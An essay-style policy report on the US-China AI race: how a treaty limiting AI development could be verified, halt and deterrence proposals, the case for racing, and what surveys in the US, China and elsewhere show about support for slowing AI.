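In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. This description makes caution look like losing, and it makes safety harder to discuss with rivals because they look like enemies. It can also lead governments to start racing, as suspicion does in an assurance game.

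Race talk has become common since then. Rendall and colleagues note that a US congressional commission called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI, and that Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Companies can also gain from such talk. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", an argument that helps a company that wants less regulation at home.

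Showing that the talk caused any of the racing is harder. Companies would have spent heavily on AI anyway to win customers, and American officials had military reasons to restrict chips. The missile gap shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up an arms race, but that mistake was about the number of Soviet missiles. American officials today may be right about how capable Chinese models are and wrong about what China intends to do with them. Race talk also hasn't ruled out diplomacy, since Trump agreed to the AI dialogue while still saying the United States had to win.

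### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement to limit AI development would need a way to check chips, data centres, training runs and what companies do with unreleased models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agreement may be politically possible only if states can verify it. Some verification methods are much closer to ready than others.

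| What to check | Main methods | In use today? | What inspectors might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Sales records, serial numbers, spot counts, location checks | Partly, mainly for export controls | Size of military and intelligence purchases |
| **Data centres** | Satellite images, power use, visits | Yes for large sites, except visits by rivals | Weak points, and how fast a country could expand |
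| **Training runs** | Logs, saved copies of the model, repeating part of the work | Only in research | Training methods and the model itself |
| **Internal use** | Resident evaluators, staff interviews, usage records | At a few companies, by invitation | Research plans and unreleased abilities |

Counting chips is a natural place to start because only a few factories can make the best ones. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and later visit data centres to check that it was where its owner said. To check a chip's location remotely, a trusted server could send a message that only that chip could answer and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore received the reply within 10 milliseconds, the round trip would be at most 2,000 kilometres. The chip would then be at most 1,000 kilometres away, and therefore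 not in China. Chips that countries had bought or made before the agreement would be much harder to trace.

Large data centres are difficult to hide. If each chip and its cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, a site with 100,000 chips would need 140 megawatts, and satellite images could show its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But the images couldn't show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

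Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check how a model was trained. Chips would regularly save a record of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep a log of the training. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether they got the same result. If a developer had falsified 1 per cent of the log, a check of 300 randomly chosen parts would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. The check can't detect training on undeclared chips, so it also needs a reliable count of chips. Inspectors would also need a computer that both sides trusted, because repeating the training requires the developer's data and methods.

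Internal use is probably the hardest to monitor. A company whose newest model writes research code may use its chips in much the same way as one serving paying customers. Reinforcement learning makes monitoring harder still, because models spend much of their training attempting tasks, as they do in use. Evaluators like those Anthropic has promised to admit could ask staff what a model was doing, but two rival governments would also have to trust the evaluators.

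### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. This would give each country some warning of what the other was about to build, without capping the training runs of either. Daley thinks this could suit both if neither expected a short lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that expected such a monopoly would have no reason to warn its rival.

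The same cluster of chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. Inspectors checking for a forbidden training run could therefore learn how quickly a country can gather computing power for a crisis, or how a company organises its most valuable work. Daley argues that AI worsens this transparency-security trade-off. Better analysis helps inspectors catch cheating, but it also helps them work out secrets from harmless-looking records, including ones they collected years earlier. The inspected country then allows less access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, and critics in the other country use that doubt to demand more access.

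Daley proposes "filterable" monitoring systems, which would reveal only whether a country was complying and would let the inspected side check what data they had collected and kept. The sensor that distinguished banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s worked this way. But identifying a missile's type is simpler than checking whether thousands of chips have stayed within a limit, and Daley calls it conjecture whether filtering would work against a hostile government. Researchers have limited what information leaks in six small verification tasks.

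Even with good instruments, governments would still have to decide how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a full ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Speed also matters, because inspectors who discover a forbidden training run after the developer has copied the finished model are too late to stop it.

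### A halt, shared limits or a joint project

The most far-reaching proposals would stop work on superintelligence until certain conditions are met. In a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, the signatories called for a ban until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another non-profit, published a draft treaty the following month. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, far fewer than today's leading models need, and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. If each H100 performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the training limit.

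The threshold is so low partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a training run at the limit could achieve after three years what now takes 27 times as much. The draft treaty would therefore also ban some research into better training methods. That ban would be harder to police, because a few people with an idea are much harder to detect than a data centre. A halt also has to cover every country that could build superintelligence, and somebody has to decide when the halt can safely be lifted.

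Shared limits would let development continue up to an agreed level or at an agreed pace. A small breach would matter less than under a total halt, just as a few hidden bombs matter less when each side may keep a hundred. But the limits have to apply to something inspectors can measure, and computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Daley notes that giving a finished model more time to reason can produce new abilities without more training.

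Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that a single international organisation develop advanced AI while its member states banned such work everywhere else. This would remove the competition to build it. In Gan's model, competition between companies accounts for much of the danger, so ending it could help greatly. But the members would have to agree on where to put the laboratory and who would control what it built. A member that left would take its scientists' knowledge with it, much as the United States would still have known how to build atomic bombs under the Baruch Plan. An organisation with no competitors could also become dangerously powerful.

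### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. If one state tried to gain control of the world through AI, others would sabotage its project, first with spies and cyberattacks, then by bombing its data centres if those failed. Knowing this, no state would try. They called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the situation fairly well.

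The threat of sabotage has to be very reliable if the prize is large. Suppose a state gets 40 if nobody tries for dominance, 100 if it tries and succeeds, and 20 if a rival sabotages it. Trying is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is at least 75 per cent. If success were worth 1,000, the chance would have to be about 98 per cent to deter the attempt.

A country knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack, but a country that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds, and it may not know how close that is. If the developer has copies of the model elsewhere, destroying a data centre delays the project but doesn't end it. The threat of sabotage would also give developers a reason to hide and scatter their chips, which would make an agreement harder to verify. And bombing another nuclear power's data centres could start the war that the policy is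 meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on how each side would escalate, but two countries that could agree on this might also be able to agree on limits on AI.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing to build superintelligence in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects it to bring a decisive military advantage, and thinks a dictatorship that got it first could make its rule permanent and worldwide. Nobody can yet verify a promise not to build it, he argues, so if the United States held back, everyone's freedom would depend on a rival keeping its word. He also argues that a large American lead would be safer than a close race. If the final safety work takes a year, a country that is 18 months ahead can do it and still finish first, but one that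 is two months ahead can't. Once its lead was secure, the United States could offer China a share of the benefits in return for restraint.

This is a serious argument, and some of the models support part of it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with open information, a longer lead makes the leader more careful. Stopping also has a drawback if companies keep buying chips in the meantime, because progress could be very sudden when work resumes.

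Rendall and colleagues reply that a race would be dangerous in three ways. First, the United States might lose. Second, the race might lead to war, since governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and each side might overestimate its own strength or fear that it was about to fall hopelessly behind. Third, developers who cut corners might lose control of the AI, and then it would matter little who had won. Rendall and colleagues also cite analysts who doubt that a lead would last, because rivals could steal the technology, and the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If they are right, coming second would be less disastrous than Aschenbrenner supposes, and there would be less reason to race.

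The argument that a lead gives time for safety work also depends on the leader using the time that way. After years of telling its companies to hurry to build that lead, the US government would have to make them stop while China was still catching up. The companies' nearest competitors are mostly other American companies, which may be only weeks behind. An 18-month lead over China would do little for safety unless the government could make all of them slow down together.

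## Surveys of what people want and expect others to do

A race can be a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, depending on how each side ranks the possible outcomes and what it expects the other side to do. Surveys are the most direct evidence of both, because researchers can ask people what they want and expect instead of guessing from what their governments and employers do.

Most pollsters ask whether AI development should slow down. The answers can't show whether people think they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because joint restraint is better than a joint race in both. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether a country should stop if inspectors had confirmed that its rival had stopped. A person with assurance-game preferences would say yes, and one with prisoner's dilemma preferences would say no.

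Pollsters more often ask whether to slow down even if a rival gets ahead. People who say yes fit neither game, because they think racing is worse than coming second. States have the same preference in the outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony.

### Slowing down, pausing and banning

The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Sixty-four per cent opposed developing superhuman AI without proof that it was safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the 64 per cent includes 30 per cent who said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34 per cent who would allow it once developers could show that it was safe. A temporary halt might satisfy only the second group.

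The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it had an interest in the result. But polling firms that don't campaign on the issue have found similar support. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67 per cent of 1,509 adults polled in July and August 2025 favoured a pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and 16 per cent opposed it. The question began by attributing the proposal to "some experts", which may have encouraged people to agree.

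In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 24–28 September 2026, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71 per cent had said "too fast" (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The two pollsters used different samples, so the lower figure in September doesn't show that people had become less worried.

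More Americans want companies to slow AI development than to stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave Americans four options for what companies should do. Forty-seven per cent said companies should slow down, and 30 per cent said they should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. Yet 68 per cent of voters supported a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

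*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, helps to explain why support for a ban varies so much. Asked to choose between pairs of policies, voters preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe, to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent. But they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it.

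The statement that 82 per cent accepted might allow more development than the ban, since today's systems could improve a lot before reaching its limit. People also tend to agree with statements when a pollster offers no alternative. Many people who support a ban in a yes-or-no poll therefore probably want some protection from dangerous AI, and would be content with standards if they thought standards would work.

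### What happens when the question mentions a rival

Pollsters have described the downside of caution on AI in several ways. A Gallup question mentioned slower development but no rival (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Quinnipiac set safety against staying at the forefront of innovation (International Business Times, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026). A Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025 gave staying ahead of countries like China as the reason for speed (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). America's New Majority Project, founded by the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, asked people about limits and speed, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

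| Pollster | Choice | Prefer caution | Prefer speed or innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep safety rules, or develop AI faster | 80% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac | Safety, or the forefront of innovation | 81% | 14% |
| Fox News | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead | About 80% | About 20% |
| America's New Majority Project | Limits, or speed, after thinking about Chinese leadership | 50% | 33% |

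Gallup ran its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. The survey's result therefore supports the polls that campaigners for regulation have paid for.

The samples and dates differ, so the wording may explain only part of the drop in the last row. But America's New Majority Project also compared the same people's answers before and after they thought about China, and support for speed rose from 19 to 33 per cent. Some may have changed their answer because they guessed what the pollster wanted.

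Two polls in 2026 addressed losing the lead more directly, with different results. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April, and a majority wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In a Politico poll in September, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). The results may differ because "stricter rules" sounds like a smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

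"Falling behind" is also vague. One person may imagine buying Chinese chatbots and another may imagine losing a war. Many Americans believe that China is ahead, and they give up little by saying they would risk a lead they think the United States has already lost. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults in which 36 per cent said China was more advanced in AI and only 12 per cent said the United States was. Another 18 per cent called them equal, and 33 per cent weren't sure.

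Respondents can also want things that a government could not achieve together. When Change Research surveyed 2,299 voters in March 2025, majorities favoured stricter rules even if those rules made American companies less competitive, but also wanted the United States to keep its lead and slow China's progress. Researchers found a similar problem in a 2018 experiment that showed Americans different messages about an AI arms race with China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* concludes that anyone warning the public about such a race needs to explain the trade-offs between policies.

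### China and other countries

The broadest evidence from outside the United States comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied three features of the proposals:

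- whether the aim was to protect people's safety or to promote innovation
- whether governments or technology companies wrote the rules
- whether the rules were national or international

Because the features varied at random, Lundgren and Tallberg could measure how much each one affected people's choices. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. On the other two features, respondents favoured governments and international rules, but by only about 3 points each.

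The two countries leading AI development differed from the rest. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference. The Chinese preference for safety over innovation could also be due to chance. These answers don't show that people in either country would reject a treaty, because the proposals didn't specify which countries would take part or how anyone would check compliance. Chinese respondents might also prefer national rules because they trust their own government more than an international body.

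Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between hypothetical climate agreements. Support was higher when an agreement cost less, included more countries and imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets. If people judged AI agreements in the same way, support for restraint would depend heavily on whether rivals joined. An experiment could test this by randomly varying whether a proposed agreement included China and whether it let inspectors visit Chinese data centres.

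Students at elite Chinese universities were optimistic about AI in a survey that the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, published in 2024. According to a summary of the survey, 80 per cent thought AI would do more good than harm, and about 85 per cent wanted their government to regulate it. The foundation's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports that only about a quarter thought AI would develop safely regardless of how much China and the United States cooperated. These students may hold influential jobs one day, but they are not typical of the Chinese public. Some may have avoided answers that seemed to criticise official policy.

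People who fear AI may still want their own side to use it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. People who saw AI as beneficial were more likely to support these uses, as the researchers had predicted. So were people who saw more risk in AI, which the researchers had not predicted. Perhaps some people think their army can't do without a dangerous technology. That would fit the security dilemma, but a correlation can't show what people were thinking.

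### AI researchers and company staff

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Roussel and colleagues cite its finding that 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster. They note that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 per cent, so the typical researcher was less worried than that finding might suggest. Those surveyed also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, so people who agree about the danger may still disagree about what to do about it.

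A 2025 Pew report compared the views of American AI experts and the public. The experts were far more optimistic about AI's effects, but more than half of each group worried that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much. The question was about domestic regulation, so the answers don't show what the experts would want if other countries refused to regulate.

Company staff know more about the pace of development, but those who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement selected themselves, so they are not a representative sample. The list can't show what share of their colleagues agreed, or how many signers would still want to slow down if a competitor did not. Some employees may also have kept quiet for fear of annoying their employer, or signed because their bosses had. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen staff at each company could answer these questions. Respondents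 could also be asked to guess how staff at rival companies would reply.

### Expecting the worst of others

Many Americans expect AI development they oppose to happen anyway. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, a majority believed someone would develop superhuman AI, and half expected developers to build expert-level AI, the stage before it, with minimal safeguards. Only 4 per cent of people surveyed by America's New Majority Project had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement.

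These answers concern what others will do, not what they want. Suppose two governments would each hold back if the other did, but each thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the other has the same preference. With the payoffs in the assurance game table, each would need to put that chance above one third to hold back, so both press ahead. A poll of their preferences would show that both preferred restraint, but not why they were racing. If each learned the other's preferences, they might stop even if the payoffs stayed the same.

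People can badly underestimate how willing others are to act on climate change. For *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, but on average people thought only 43 per cent of their compatriots would. The AI polls described above don't measure whether people misjudge one another in this way. Americans and Chinese people may misjudge each other even more, because they read different news and seldom meet. But low trust could also be justified, in which case telling each side what the other wanted would not help.

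These attitudes may be hard to change with a short message. Mikko, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, ran two randomised experiments to test whether a short exercise would make Americans keener on international cooperation. In one, they were asked whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligence. In the other, they imagined being president and decided whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise had a statistically significant effect, but the experiments had only 39 and 40 participants, so they could have detected only a very large effect.

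### From public opinion to government policy

Public worry about AI may be rising. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The questions differ, so the true rise may be smaller. Roussel and colleagues argue that growing concern makes a moratorium more likely to serve states' own interests. But their model uses governments' payoffs, and governments may judge the danger differently from voters.

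President Trump has resisted slowing AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 per cent of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI, but his own voters are closer to his view. Pew Research Center found that 54 per cent of Republicans think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. Politicians may also lose few votes by ignoring the majority, since about four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI and many people vote on other issues.

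Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, so public opinion there is an even weaker guide to policy. In the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, people with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did. If officials resemble this group, polls of the whole population will overstate how willing governments are to slow down.
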